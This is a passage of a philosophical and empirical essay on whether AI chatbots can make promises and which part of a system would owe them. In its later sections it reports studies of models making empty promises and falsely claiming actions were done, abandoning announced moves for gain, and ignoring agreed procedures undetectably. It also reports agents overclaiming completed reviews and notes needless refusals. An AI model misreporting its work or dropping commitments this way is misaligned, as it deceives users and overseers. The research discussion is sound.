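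Gilbert's own requirement is stricter, though still modest. In one of her examples, Sophia decides to have lunch at Cafe Rosso, then absent-mindedly walks the other way. This is a mistake because of her own decision. For the chatbot's reply to express readiness in Gilbert's sense, something in the system would have to work like Sophia's decision, lasting beyond the reply and making a missed reminder count as the system's own error. The system would also have to treat the arrangement as one it couldn't drop without the woman's agreement, and each side would have to know where the other stood. A review of Gilbert's earlier book *Joint Commitment* describes this common knowledge as layers of true belief, in which each side believes something, believes that the other believes it, and so on. The chatbot's reply is poor evidence that the system meets any of these conditions, though an assistant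 that kept a record of its promises and consulted it before acting would have part of what they require.

Expressing readiness is probably not enough to create a commitment, even between people. Butterfill, in the lecture notes *Are There Joint Commitments?*, objects that several people can express their readiness to lift a table without lifting it. Someone can likewise be ready to commit and never do so. Gilbert has conceded that there may be no very helpful way to analyse the notion of expressing readiness further. Perhaps Lily's "yes" is itself her commitment. That would bring back Searle's essential condition, that the speaker intend her words to bind her, and the chatbot would be no better able to make a commitment than before.

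Gilbert's theory does allow for a case in which the chatbot needs no will. If Jane tells her husband Tom to decide where they go, and he agrees, his later decision commits them both. A company and its customer could similarly agree that the company will carry out whatever its chatbot schedules. The chatbot's output would then determine what the company owes without the chatbot having agreed to anything, much as a coin toss can determine who does the washing-up.

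### Obligations as an assignable bundle

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a status that communities confer because it solves some problem, and considers it a mistake to look for an inner property that makes something a person. It defines personhood as an "addressable bundle of obligations", which includes both what the holder owes others and what others owe the holder. Communities can assign these obligations separately, much as property rights can be divided so that a farmer may graze a field he has no power to sell. A community could therefore make an AI system liable for damage without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious.

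A holder is addressable if people can identify it, communicate with it and make it subject to consequences. Human beings have bodies, names and identity papers, while a corporation has a registration, a headquarters and a designated agent. An AI system might have an entry in a public register or a cryptographic key. The condition is restrictive, because a program that could copy itself and take a new name after every complaint would be very hard to hold to its obligations. Leibo and colleagues compare this tactic to closing a company to escape its debts and opening a new one.

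The main example of assigned responsibility is the ship. Shipowners are often abroad or hidden behind several companies, so maritime law lets a claimant sue the vessel itself. The authorities can arrest it, and if the owners don't appear and settle the claim, a court can order its sale to pay the judgment. The Whanganui River in New Zealand, which became a legal person in 2017, illustrates the other half of the bundle, the obligations that others owe to an entity. The local Māori people regard the river as an ancestor that has shaped their lives, and believe they owe it care in return.

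| Holder | What people recognise | Who acts when something is due |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banknote | That it is money | The people who pay with it or must accept it |
| Judge | Her authority to decide cases | The judge |
| Corporation | Its property, contracts and debts | Its directors and employees |
| Ship | That a claimant can sue it | Its owners, or a court that orders its sale |
| River | Its claim to care | Its guardians |

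Leibo and colleagues are most concerned about an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it harms someone, there may be nobody to sue. They propose treating the system rather like a ship, by registering it, requiring it to hold capital or insurance, and seizing these when it causes damage. They compare this with the *peculium* of Roman law, a fund that a slave could use for business and whose value capped what the owner had to pay.

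This would help the victims, but so would a compulsory insurance fund, which need not be called a person. The ship is also a weaker precedent than it looks, since arresting a ship works partly because its owners want it back, and this system has no owners.

### What the holder has to be able to do

If social recognition is enough to create an obligation, a town can declare that its bridge has a duty to carry traffic safely. After a collapse, the victims could sue the bridge and collect its scrap value, but nobody could have reminded the bridge of its duty before it fell. Leibo and colleagues could answer that such a status is possible but pointless, since they want communities to assign only useful obligations. This is fair, but whether an obligation is useful often depends on what its holder can do. Compensation requires only assets, and removing a faulty system requires only a way to shut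 it down. Deterrence requires a holder that can foresee a penalty and change its behaviour to avoid it. Communities therefore still have to consider the capacities that Leibo and colleagues hoped to set aside when they decide which obligations would work.

They also explain being obliged to follow a norm as facing sanctions for breaking it. This account leaves out a man who breaks a promise to a friend who has since died, when nobody else knew of the promise. He will face no sanction, but he was still obliged to keep it. A ship can be legally liable to seizure, but that status involves less than owing somebody a reminder does.

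A promise is useful before anything has gone wrong. At half past eight the woman can ask whether the reminder is still coming, agree to a later time or let the promiser off. For this she needs a party that can recognise that it owes something to her in particular, let this guide what it does when other requests arrive, and do what it promised. An asset that a court can sell doesn't help her at that point. Consciousness may not be necessary for any of this. Leibo and colleagues give the example of an AI system that executes a will, where what matters is its faithfulness to the dead person's values, its consistency and its competence. They are right that one can assess these without a theory of consciousness, but they are still capacities, and a ship has none of them.

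Declaring that an agent has a duty does not make the agent able to perform it. Marino, Sileno and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability*, prove this for a formal model that records what agents can do separately from their duties and powers. In their example, an owner leaves goods with a broker and instructs him to sell them. The broker goes bankrupt and a creditor seizes the goods, but the duty to sell them is still on record. They call a duty "ungrounded" if no action that would fulfil it is both within its holder's repertoire and still reachable from the present situation. Changing the rules about duties does not change which actions are possible. This follows almost directly from how they set up the model, but it clarifies a designer's options. If a chatbot has a duty to send reminders and no means of sending them, someone must either withdraw the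 duty or add a scheduling tool. Marino and colleagues favour withdrawing the duty unless there is an independent reason to let the system do more.

A person can still have an obligation that they currently can't meet. A bankrupt shopkeeper still owes her suppliers, but unlike the bridge, she could understand the debt when she took it on and can negotiate over it now.

Searle doesn't think recognition justifies whatever it creates. He regards human rights as a status that people assign to everyone simply for being human, but he thinks defending them requires a theory of human nature and of what is valuable. For example, he thinks free speech matters because speaking is essential to a full human life. We can ask for the same kind of defence when someone proposes giving duties to software.

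Relying on recognition alone is also risky in practice. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) discusses the view that society owes care to whatever it perceives as deserving it, and points out that an AI system's status would then follow directly from its interface. The same problem arises with duties, because a company could give its chatbot a name and a confident manner and then refer customers with complaints to the chatbot.

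### Institutional words without the institution

A judge can send someone to prison by saying "I sentence you to ten years", but a language model that produces the same words cannot. Ceresa and Ceresa (2026), in *The Democratic Ontology Deficit*, argue that models reproduce such speech without the role, obligation and accountability that give it force. In training, a judge's ruling and a forum post about sentencing are both text to predict, but the ruling's authority depends on who speaks and in what position. Ceresa and Ceresa therefore expect models to blur roles. For example, if a student, a teacher and a principal ask about the same fight at school, a model may give them all general advice, even though the teacher has to document the incident and the principal has to apply the district's policy.

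Researchers tested three models by finding directions in the models' internal activity that corresponded to honesty and to four civic ideas, including role. They then measured which way each model leaned on scenarios without any particular framing. Honesty scored 0.707 and civic role −0.047. In Llama 3, honesty rose to 0.905 while the civic measures did not improve. The models were small, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and are now old. The test also measured only how a model leans when nobody has mentioned an institution, so a model could score badly and still distinguish a ruling from a forum post when the context makes clear which is which.

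The best reply to Ceresa and Ceresa starts from their acceptance of Searle's view that a judge becomes a judge partly through a speech act, which other people perform. A law professor may understand sentencing better than any judge and still be unable to sentence anyone. We can therefore infer little about a model's grasp of institutional language from its lack of a role, and people could give it one. *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (2022) advised that conversational agents should, in most contexts, avoid performative statements, which make something so by saying it. Leibo and colleagues report that Albania's government has since claimed to have appointed an AI agent as its minister for public procurement.

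Models can also keep track of roles better when they have a record of their commitments. In the workplace experiment, gpt-6-luna handled 49 per cent of cases correctly when it had only the written rule about who could cancel, and 83 per cent when it also kept a ledger of its promises and to whom it owed them. Agents may also develop roles among themselves. *The Hermon Moment* (2026) describes AI agents that shared a message board and behaved as if offices and conventions bound them, although no institution could hold the group responsible.

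Ceresa and Ceresa's argument about accountability is stronger. People can appeal against a judge's decision and hold her responsible for misconduct. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* maintains that in public administration humans can and must take responsibility, and that artificial agents cannot. If Albania's AI minister awarded a disastrous contract, a person would have to explain it to parliament. Parliament could demand the minister's dismissal, but would first have to work out whether that meant closing an account, replacing the software around the underlying model, or withdrawing the model itself, which may have many other users.

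## Which part of an AI system would owe the obligation

When an AI minister fails, it is hard to work out what to dismiss, and the woman who was promised a reminder faces the same difficulty. If a chatbot can owe people things, and "I'll remind you tomorrow at nine" was a promise, then the "I" must refer to something that will still exist at nine and that she can find. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, trace this requirement to John Locke, who called "person" a forensic term. On their reading, he meant that we can hold someone to a promise, or blame them for breaking it, only if they persist over time.

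The obligation could fall on the trained weights, a running copy of the model, the conversation, the character the model presents, or the whole deployed system with its memory and tools.

### Weights and running copies

The weights last until the company changes or replaces them, and the company can copy them exactly. The same weights serve all its users, so if the weights owed the obligation, they would owe every reminder the model had promised to anyone. Some companies also publish their weights. A stranger who ran a downloaded copy on a laptop would then be running the thing that owes the woman her reminder, which is hard to believe.

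Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, also denies that people are talking to the model itself. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, list his reasons: a model is an abstract function that need not be running anywhere, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves too differently across conversations to have one coherent character. The lack of change matters most for a debt. People are still bound by promises they have forgotten, but in ordinary use a promise never changes the weights at all. The woman could identify the weights only by a version name on her screen, and she would have to trust the company that the name was accurate.

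A running copy is at least a physical thing, a chip or group of chips doing the computation. But companies spread each conversation over many machines, so one step may run in New York, the next in Texas and the third in California. Each machine also handles several people's conversations at once. The chip that computed the woman's promise is probably doing other work by now, and she can't find out which one it was. Alexander and Simon think persistent identity may be easier to certify in some robots, such as one whose memory is inside it, serves no other system and cannot be backed up.

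### The conversation

Chalmers concludes that people talk to a virtual entity tied to the conversation, which he calls a thread. He defines a thread as a series of running instances in which each new instance receives the previous one's conversational history as its context (quoted in Congdon 2025, *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*). Chalmers says that threads have "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", meaning that we can interpret their behaviour as if they believed and wanted things. He admits that even simple systems have these, such as a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the apartment.

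Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance, which is one model running on one conversation, regardless of which servers run it. Unlike a thread, it ends if the company switches models partway through. They prefer it because a model stores intermediate results for each token and uses them later. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" became active before the model had written any of the line, and it influenced the line to end with that word. If a different model took over after two words, it would have to compute its own results from the transcript, and might end the line with "habit". When the same model moves to another server, it recomputes almost exactly the same results, so the virtual instance plausibly continues.

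This is good evidence that a plan can disappear when the model changes. But a debt doesn't depend on the debtor keeping a plan in mind, and the promise remains in the transcript for any model to read. Reading a promise isn't enough to be bound by it, however. If a new employee finds a promise in her predecessor's letters, whether she has to keep it depends on further facts. Birch, whose view Beckmann and Butlin reject, thinks that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, and calls the persisting interlocutor an illusion. If he is right, the model is in the new employee's position every time it computes a token.

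The woman can easily find the conversation in her list of chats, but it is also easy to copy. If she edits a message that came after the promise and continues from there, she may end up with two conversations that contain the same promise. Chalmers's definition doesn't rule out an instance having two successors, so it doesn't determine which of them owes her the reminder.

### The character

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Murray Shanahan et al., 2023) compares the model to a simulator and distinguishes it from the characters it plays. The paper denies that the model has a voice of its own behind these characters, and concludes that "it is role-play all the way down". On this view, "I'll remind you" is a line spoken by a helpful assistant in a kind of play, and Searle's conditions exclude promises made in plays. But the paper adds that the difference between playing someone who acts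 and really acting starts to look "a little moot" once the role-play can send emails; similarly, a character that sets a real reminder has done more than an actor does on stage.

*Conversing with a Conversational Agent* (2026) argues that conversation with a language model is real conversation. It distinguishes pretending to do something, which requires a person who pretends, from reproducing a process, as a computer model of a storm does. A language model is not an individual who decides to pretend to converse, so comparing it to an actor is misleading. The paper may well be right about conversation, which consists largely of taking in messages and answering them. But a promise also requires someone who is bound by it, and exchanging messages is not enough to provide that person or thing.

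Researchers have since found that some characters have a fairly stable basis inside the model. Lu and colleagues had three open-weight models play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and recorded the models' internal activity. In one model, four dimensions accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in this activity between roles. In all three, the main dimension ran from the usual helpful assistant to characters such as ghosts and demons. Beckmann and Butlin therefore take two more candidates seriously: a character within one conversation, and a character across all of a model's conversations.

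A character the chatbot plays would be a poor candidate for the part that owes the woman her reminder. If she asked the chatbot to play a pirate for the rest of the evening, the character would change, but she would still expect her reminder. A character that spanned all conversations would owe everybody's reminders, as the weights would.

The part of the system that owes the obligation would also be hard to identify. Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, suggests that people can recognise a reply as typical of Claude without knowing which model or process produced it, much as listeners recognise a guitar solo as typical of David Gilmour. But other guitarists can play like Gilmour, and another model or a human parodist can write like Claude. Someone owed money by Gilmour would need to find Gilmour himself, not a guitarist who sounds like him. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) presents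 a benchmark for how faithfully AI agents keep to an assigned identity, but it doesn't treat a good score as proof that two runs belong to the same party.

### The deployed system

Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, define an agent by what it keeps when its other parts change:

P_t = (I_t, M_t, B_t)

Zhao and Zhao define a persisting agent by its identity record, its memory and unfinished work, and its own code, instructions and tools. They treat the model, runtime, computer and chat app as replaceable. They moved one such agent from a laptop to a desktop and back, then replaced its OpenAI model and runtime with Anthropic's, then moved it from Slack to Telegram. Its identity record, memory and 22 past task numbers survived. They use "identity" in a purely functional sense and don't claim that the agent is a person.

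If someone copies all these files to a second server, both copies have the same name and memories. Zhao and Zhao write that "copying memory does not copy authority". To move an agent, its operators first stop the old copy and block it from taking on work. They then check the files at the new location and give the new copy a higher authority number, and the software rejects any action that carries an old number. In their tests, the old copies would not restart. The method assumes that operators are honest and that the software checks the numbers. A rogue copy with working passwords could still send messages.

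The woman can find the deployed system through her account. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) points out that a surviving account and chat history don't determine whether users will feel they are dealing with the same agent. That feeling matters to someone attached to a companion robot, but a creditor doesn't need it, just as a bank's customers can still withdraw their savings when they no longer recognise anyone at the branch.

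### The reminder after four changes

The table shows what would be left of each candidate at nine o'clock after four changes that are easy to make to software.

| Candidate | The conversation closes | A thousand copies run at once | The provider replaces the model overnight | The memory file moves to a different model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Unchanged | The same numbers in a thousand places | In an archive, or deleted | Left behind |
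| Running copy | Busy with other work | One of a thousand | Shut down | Left behind |
| Conversation | A stored transcript | One or a thousand, depending on whether anyone copied it | Continues as a thread, ends as a virtual instance | Continues as a thread if the transcript moves too |
| Character | Active in other conversations | One character in a thousand places | May change | May change |
| Deployed system | Continues | One, if only one copy has authority | Continues | Continues, if authority moves too |

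Only the woman can release the debtor, so the obligation survives the end of the conversation. If the debtor is a thread, it now has no running instance, but Alexander and Simon argue that a paused system still exists as long as its weights and state survive. The thread would still owe the reminder, but something would have to restart it. The deployed system also remains bound, and can keep the promise if it has saved the reminder and has a scheduler.

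If a thousand copies of the system are only serving other customers, the one with the woman's account still owes her the reminder. The difficulty arises if someone copies her conversation and memory a thousand times. She is owed one reminder, but if she tells one copy not to send it, the other 999 still might. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out Promise Theory, whose basic rule is that no agent may promise anything on another's behalf. Under that rule, one copy's promise would not bind other copies that already existed. The rule doesn't help with copies made afterwards, since each has an equally good claim to be the one that promised. Under Zhao and Zhao's rules, only the copy with authority would be bound. Without such rules, she may be unable to find any particular copy. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that agents can currently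 create lasting copies of themselves with no registration and no record of the legal authority under which each acts.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) would group copies by their goals. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whenever either of them does wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, blaming Anna won't deter her. If both are happy as long as either gets what she wants, only punishing both will work. Grouping by goals is a good way to decide whom to punish, but it works poorly for deciding who owes the reminder. If a husband promises to help a friend move house, his wife hasn't promised anything, even if the couple share all their goals.

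If the weights owed the obligation, a company could cancel all its chatbot's promises by releasing an update. Keeping the old weights in an archive, as Anthropic has committed to do with its models, would preserve what owed the obligation, but no one would get a promised reminder. The deployed system is still bound after the update, which is surely what users expect. A woman who missed her phone call because the reminder never came would not be satisfied to hear that the old model had made the promise.

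The last change is the hardest. Suppose she moves her memory file, which includes a note about the reminder, to a rival company's assistant. Having information about a promise doesn't bind the new assistant to keep it, just as buying a second-hand diary doesn't bind the buyer to keep the appointments in it. The old system is still bound if it is still running, but if it has shut down and handed over its authority, Zhao and Zhao's rules would treat the new one as its continuation. The woman may have agreed to this by moving the file, but the rival company also has to accept the arrangement, since otherwise its customers could bind it to any promise they liked.

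### Succession by rule

The deployed system survives these changes largely because its designers have written rules about what counts as continuing it. Corporations persist in a similar way. Arbel and colleagues observe that a corporation, like the ship of Theseus, can replace every part and remain the same entity. When one company absorbs another in a merger, it normally becomes liable for the other's debts.

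People need such rules less often, because one body usually goes with one set of memories. Chalmers discusses an exception from the television series *Severance*, whose characters have separate memories at work and at home. He is sympathetic to psychological views of identity, which suggest that the office self and the home self are different people. If the office self borrows twenty dollars from a colleague who later runs into the home self, the colleague will surely want his money back, since the two selves share a wallet. One can think that they are different people and still accept a rule that makes each liable for the other's debts.

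A provider could adopt a similar rule for reminders, under which whichever system controls the woman's account at nine owes her whatever earlier systems promised through it. If the rule also allowed only one system to control the account, it would settle who owes the reminder in all four cases. It would do so only by stipulation, but the law of mergers also assigns a merged company's debts by stipulation, and people still regard those debts as real.

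Such a rule would work just as well for the alarm clocks on the woman's bedside table, even though they cannot owe her anything. A succession rule determines where an obligation goes only if its holders can have obligations. Merged companies meet this condition because the surviving company acquires assets and staff along with the debts, so somebody can read the contract and pay.

Arbel and colleagues think that a legal rule could help create the agent it applies to. They propose the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems run, in which an act counts as the company's only if it carries the company's digital certificate. The AI managers would need the company's money and computing power to pursue their goals, so they would have reason to share control only with systems with the same goals. Badly organised A-corps would run out of money. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors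 to behave like single agents with stable goals and to take care to avoid paying damages.

If this happened, a legal fiction would gradually become a fairly accurate description. But that depends on AI systems having goals that last beyond a conversation and that money can advance, and a chatbot that sends reminders may have no such goals. Also, the woman's debtor would be the A-corp, which is a company. The AI systems inside it would be like its employees, who don't personally owe what the company has promised.

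## What a system needs in order to make and keep a promise

Even if everyone agrees who owes the woman her reminder, the reminder still has to arrive. Computer scientists who build systems of many interacting programs have studied such commitments for decades, because one program often depends on another to do something later. Munindar Singh, in 1999, and Nicoletta Fornara and Marco Colombetti, in 2004, treated a commitment as a relation between two parties, not as persistence in an intention. Following them, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, write a commitment as a list of six items:

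c = ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩

Once the condition φ holds, the debtor x owes the creditor y the action α within the time window δ, unless the release ρ frees the debtor.

| Item | In the reminder |
| --- | --- |
| Debtor (x) | Whoever the "I" commits, taken here to be the deployed assistant |
| Creditor (y) | The woman |
| Condition (φ) | It is nine o'clock tomorrow |
| Action (α) | Reminding her about the phone call |
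| Time window (δ) | From nine until it is too late to make the call |
| Release (ρ) | The woman telling the assistant that she no longer needs the reminder |

The last two items aren't in the reply, so the table fills them in with what most people would assume.

The commitment begins with the reply, if the reply is a promise at all. Until nine, the woman can rely on the commitment but has nothing to complain about. If the assistant reminds her in time, it discharges the commitment. If she writes at half past eight that she has already made the call, she releases the assistant. The assistant might also cancel the commitment by telling her that no reminder will come. A program can cancel by deleting an entry, but cancelling a commitment between people usually leaves the creditor with a complaint. If the time for the reminder passes with no reminder and no release, the assistant is in breach.

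The notation is useful because software can follow these steps exactly. But a commitment is still well-formed with any name in the debtor's place, even an alarm clock's. The notation describes what the debtor, x, would owe, provided that x is the kind of thing that can owe it.

### Promises that nothing can carry out

Whether the assistant could send the reminder depends on its tools and on four facts about its runtime: whether it can act after the current reply, schedule later actions, remember things between conversations, and create obligations for other people. Tang and colleagues call a commitment feasible if some sequence of actions open to the assistant would carry out α when φ holds and within δ. Otherwise the commitment is empty, for one or more of these reasons:

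- **Capability:** no tool performs the action, as when an assistant without email promises to email a summary.
- **Timing:** the assistant won't be running at the promised time and nothing can start it. "I'll remind you tomorrow" fails in this way when there is no scheduler.
- **Agency:** somebody else has to act and the assistant can't pass the task on. "A colleague will call you back" is empty if the assistant has no way to contact a colleague.

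An assistant that has a scheduler must also use it. A feasible promise is "anchored" if the assistant calls a suitable tool before ending its turn, and "unanchored" if the promise needed such a call and the assistant didn't make one. The test checks only whether the assistant made the right kind of call, so a reminder set for nine in the evening would pass even if the user had asked for nine in the morning. Saying "Done! Reminder set" without making a call is a false report rather than a promise, so it belongs in a separate category.

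An empty commitment can still bind the speaker, even though someone who promises is supposed to be able to perform. Suppose someone promises a friend a lift to the airport, not knowing that thieves took her car overnight. She can't provide the lift, but she owes her friend at least a phone call, and perhaps a taxi. Whether a promise is empty also depends on who owes it. If the company owes the reminder, an employee could ring the woman at nine, so a call the assistant can't make may only be inconvenient for the company.

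To measure how often assistants make such promises, Tang and colleagues assembled 293 requests for something to happen later. There were 93 requests for reminders or follow-ups, and 50 each for monitoring an event, arranging a callback, delivering something later and remembering something for the next conversation. They tested four open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Ministral families, in five setups. They ran each setup with and without a short paragraph of facts about the runtime in the model's instructions. The table gives the percentage of replies that contained an empty promise, an unanchored promise or a false report of a completed action.

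| Setup | Nothing stated about the runtime | Facts stated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No tools | 45.9 | 25.0 |
| Basic tools, such as a clock and a calculator | 32.8 | 19.5 |
| Basic tools and a scheduler | 14.8 | 14.7 |
| Basic tools and a memory | 28.8 | 22.6 |
| Basic tools and a way to pass cases to human staff | 23.7 | 15.4 |

With no tools and nothing stated, 37.2 per cent of replies contained an empty promise and 8.7 per cent a false report. Most of the others honestly declined. Failure rates ranged from 35.5 per cent for the Qwen model to 59.7 per cent for Ministral, but the kind of request mattered more. The models failed in 82 per cent of replies when asked to remember something for next time, compared with 28 per cent for reminders. With a scheduler, the rate for reminders fell to 3 per cent. Even small models therefore handle requests like the woman's fairly well. The overall rate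 depends a good deal on the mix of requests, just over half of which came from hand-written templates. The failure rate was 26.2 per cent on requests taken from real voice-assistant commands.

Those last figures cover two roles, a general assistant and a support agent for a fictional energy company, while the table covers only the general assistant. The support agent failed less often, but it made more promises on other people's behalf. With no tools, 27.3 per cent of its commitments were empty because a colleague or team would have had to carry them out, compared with 1.3 per cent for the general assistant. This is awkward for companies, because customers have good reason to treat such a promise as the company's own.

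Software labelled the replies. A language model extracted every promise of later action without seeing which tools were available. Fixed rules then determined, in nearly all cases, whether the promise was feasible and anchored, and the same model labelled the rest of the reply, including whether it declined the request. Two people checked 300 replies, 100 of which they both labelled. They agreed almost perfectly about the outcome, with a kappa of 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The software's kappa against them was 0.70. It caught 92 per cent of the failures they found, but they accepted only 69 per cent of the failures it flagged, mostly because it misclassified honest refusals and clarifying questions as empty promises. With every disputed flag excluded, the failure rate with no tools is still at least 31.5 per cent.

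OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model, failed in only 4.4 per cent of replies with no tools and nothing stated, mainly because it declined in 81.6 per cent of them. It also judged all the replies, including its own, and ran at different settings from the other models, but lenient marking is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. Given a scheduler, it made a suitable call in 34.8 per cent of its replies and often asked a question first, such as what time the user wanted.

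Tang and colleagues also tried three remedies on the small models. The first was the paragraph of facts. The second was a "capability card", which added rules such as never promising a later action without scheduling it. The third was to run the checker on each finished reply and have the model rewrite the ones it flagged. A model that refuses everything never makes an empty promise, so they also counted needless refusals, in which the model declined something it could have done. The changes are in percentage points.

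| Remedy | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Needless refusals with a scheduler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stating the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Capability card | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Checking and rewriting | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Rewriting seems to offer the best trade-off, although it raised needless refusals by 5 points in the setup with a memory. But it changes only the text, so if the assistant has promised a reminder without scheduling one, the woman gets an honest correction and still no reminder, even though a scheduler was available. None of the remedies reliably got the models to use the scheduler.

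### Remembering at the right time

Even if the promise is feasible and the assistant is running at nine, it still has to remember to act then. Psychologists call this prospective memory, and it differs from being able to recall an intention when asked.

Liu and Gabriel (2026), in *PM-Bench*, tested it with a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step a model continued with some everyday activity and decided whether any of 81 tasks had fallen due. Some tasks depended on a clock or an inbox that the model could see only if it chose to look. The score was

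F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of tasks the model did when they were due, FP the number of actions it took when they weren't due, and FN the number of due tasks it missed. Acting at every step therefore doesn't pay. Liu and Gabriel compared eight ways of organising the agent. The best let the model switch on periodic prompts to check for changes, and averaged 65.1 per cent across eight models. GPT-5.4 reached 79.1 per cent with it. On tasks that the model learned about on one day and had to do on a later one, no arrangement averaged better than half.

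A running to-do list raised the average score from 60.0 to 62.8 per cent but lowered success on those later-day tasks from 44.6 to 37.5 per cent. Each run had only seven such tasks, so the drop amounts to four tasks out of 56 and may well be noise. Still, the result gives no reason to think that writing an intention down is enough. When the software prompted the models more often, every 30 simulated minutes, their mistimed actions rose from 199 to 489.

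*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models give useful reminders that nobody has asked for. For example, a user mentions putting a cello in the boot of a taxi, talks about other things, and later writes that he has arrived. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.2 gave the needed warning in 98 per cent of straightforward cases, but it correctly kept quiet in only 44 per cent of matched cases where the danger had passed. The older GPT-4o kept quiet in 83 per cent of those cases but gave only 63 per cent of the needed warnings. Leading models could nearly always state the relevant fact when asked for it, even after very long conversations, so their lapses weren't simply due to lost information. An assistant that has promised a reminder needs the same ability to recognise when to give it, although these lapses weren't broken promises, since the models had promised nothing.

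### Breaking a promise and reporting on it

A debtor may also remember a promise perfectly well and find something better to do. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, put nine models into six games in which players announce a move and then choose one in private. In one game, five diners split a bill equally. An expensive dish gives $10 worth of enjoyment and costs $8, while a cheap one gives $5 worth and costs $2. A diner who has announced the cheap dish and orders the expensive one gains $5 of enjoyment and pays a fifth of the extra $6:

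5 − 6/5 = 3.80

The other four pay $4.80 between them for nothing, so the group as a whole is a dollar worse off.

Across all the games, the models departed from the announcement in 56.6 per cent of cases, and averages ranged from 29.4 per cent for Qwen3-30B to 68.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. They took 72.9 per cent of the opportunities to gain without harming the group and 38.4 per cent of those to gain at its expense. Most models' written reasoning usually contained little or no acknowledgement that they were going back on the announcement.

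This is weaker evidence about promises than it seems, because the models had not made the announcements themselves. The prompt stated that the model had announced a certain move and that its goal was to maximise its payout in a game played only once. Shi and colleagues reply that a model willing to abandon an assigned announcement would probably abandon its own. They may be right, but people often care more about keeping their own word than about keeping a promise someone else has attributed to them. The experiment does show that these models give an announcement little weight when they are also instructed to make money. This is consistent with the workplace study, in which assistants dropped a promise because a colleague with no authority over it told them to.

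People also make promises about how they will do a job. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) asked six models, all of them now old, to check 50 files one at a time, but also gave them a tool that could process the files in a batch. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten sessions and used the batch tool every time. Under the plainest wording, none of the six models followed the procedure in any of 60 sessions. But when the instruction expressly forbade batch reading, four of the models followed it at least 90 per cent of the time. Removing the batch tool raised compliance from zero to about 75 per cent, and a single correction from the user fixed all 30 of the sessions in which Shin tried it.

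Shin offers a proof that such gaps are inevitable when training rewards only what a model writes. As the proof assumes, two models can earn the same reward for their text while behaving differently. But training could still produce the one that does as it said, and developers can also reward actions. Shin's evidence about detection is more persuasive. Nine people read the models' text without seeing the tool calls, and their majority verdict identified none of the 15 sessions in which the model had complied. The log of tool calls almost always showed whether it had.

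The recipient of a promise often has only the promisor's word that the job is done. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve recent models to review collections of files and compared their final reports with the logs. A single distinctive line from a file was enough for it to count as opened. Even so, the agent left at least one file unopened in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs. Of those incomplete runs, 52.8 per cent ended with a false claim to have reviewed everything, and another 27.5 per cent ended with a report that didn't mention the omission. The combined rate for these two outcomes ranged from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna.

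Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58 per cent of the defects planted in the collections, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had opened every file. In a follow-up experiment, requiring agents to share the work with subordinate agents led them to open more files, but when reviews were still incomplete, the reports on them were no more honest. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to be long and demanding, so one shouldn't expect such rates for a simple reminder. But their models were far more capable than the small ones that made empty promises, and this greater capability didn't make the reports on unfinished work more honest.

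### Recording and transferring duties

One response is to take the record out of the model's hands. Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, built a separate memory that stores each pending intention as

m = ⟨id, g, c, ω, P⟩

Here id is a label, g the goal, c the condition for acting, ω whether to act once or repeatedly, and P a set of references to the messages that support the intention. When something relevant happens, the system decides whether to act, wait or look for a missing fact. This raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on Liu and Gabriel's test from 52 to 76 per cent, and its false-alarm rate fell from 22.5 to 10 per cent.

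Unlike the commitment tuple, this record has no place for a debtor or a creditor. It can hold "remind her at nine", but not who is entitled to the reminder or who may waive it. The system also deletes a one-off intention as soon as it issues the action, and Bei and colleagues point out that issuing an action does not verify that the user's goal was met. If the notification goes to a phone with a flat battery, the woman has not been reminded, but the memory lists nothing outstanding.

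Other systems do record who holds each duty. Milosevic and Rabhi's *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns* (2026) uses an international standard for describing large computer systems, in which a "burden" token stands for an obligation, a "permit" for a permission and an "embargo" for a prohibition. In their example, a system matches patients to clinical trials. One program holds the burden of checking that a patient has consented, another holds a permit to read the data, and an embargo forbids any AI system to enrol a patient by itself. A holder can pass a burden to another party, and the system logs the transfer so that an auditor can trace it.

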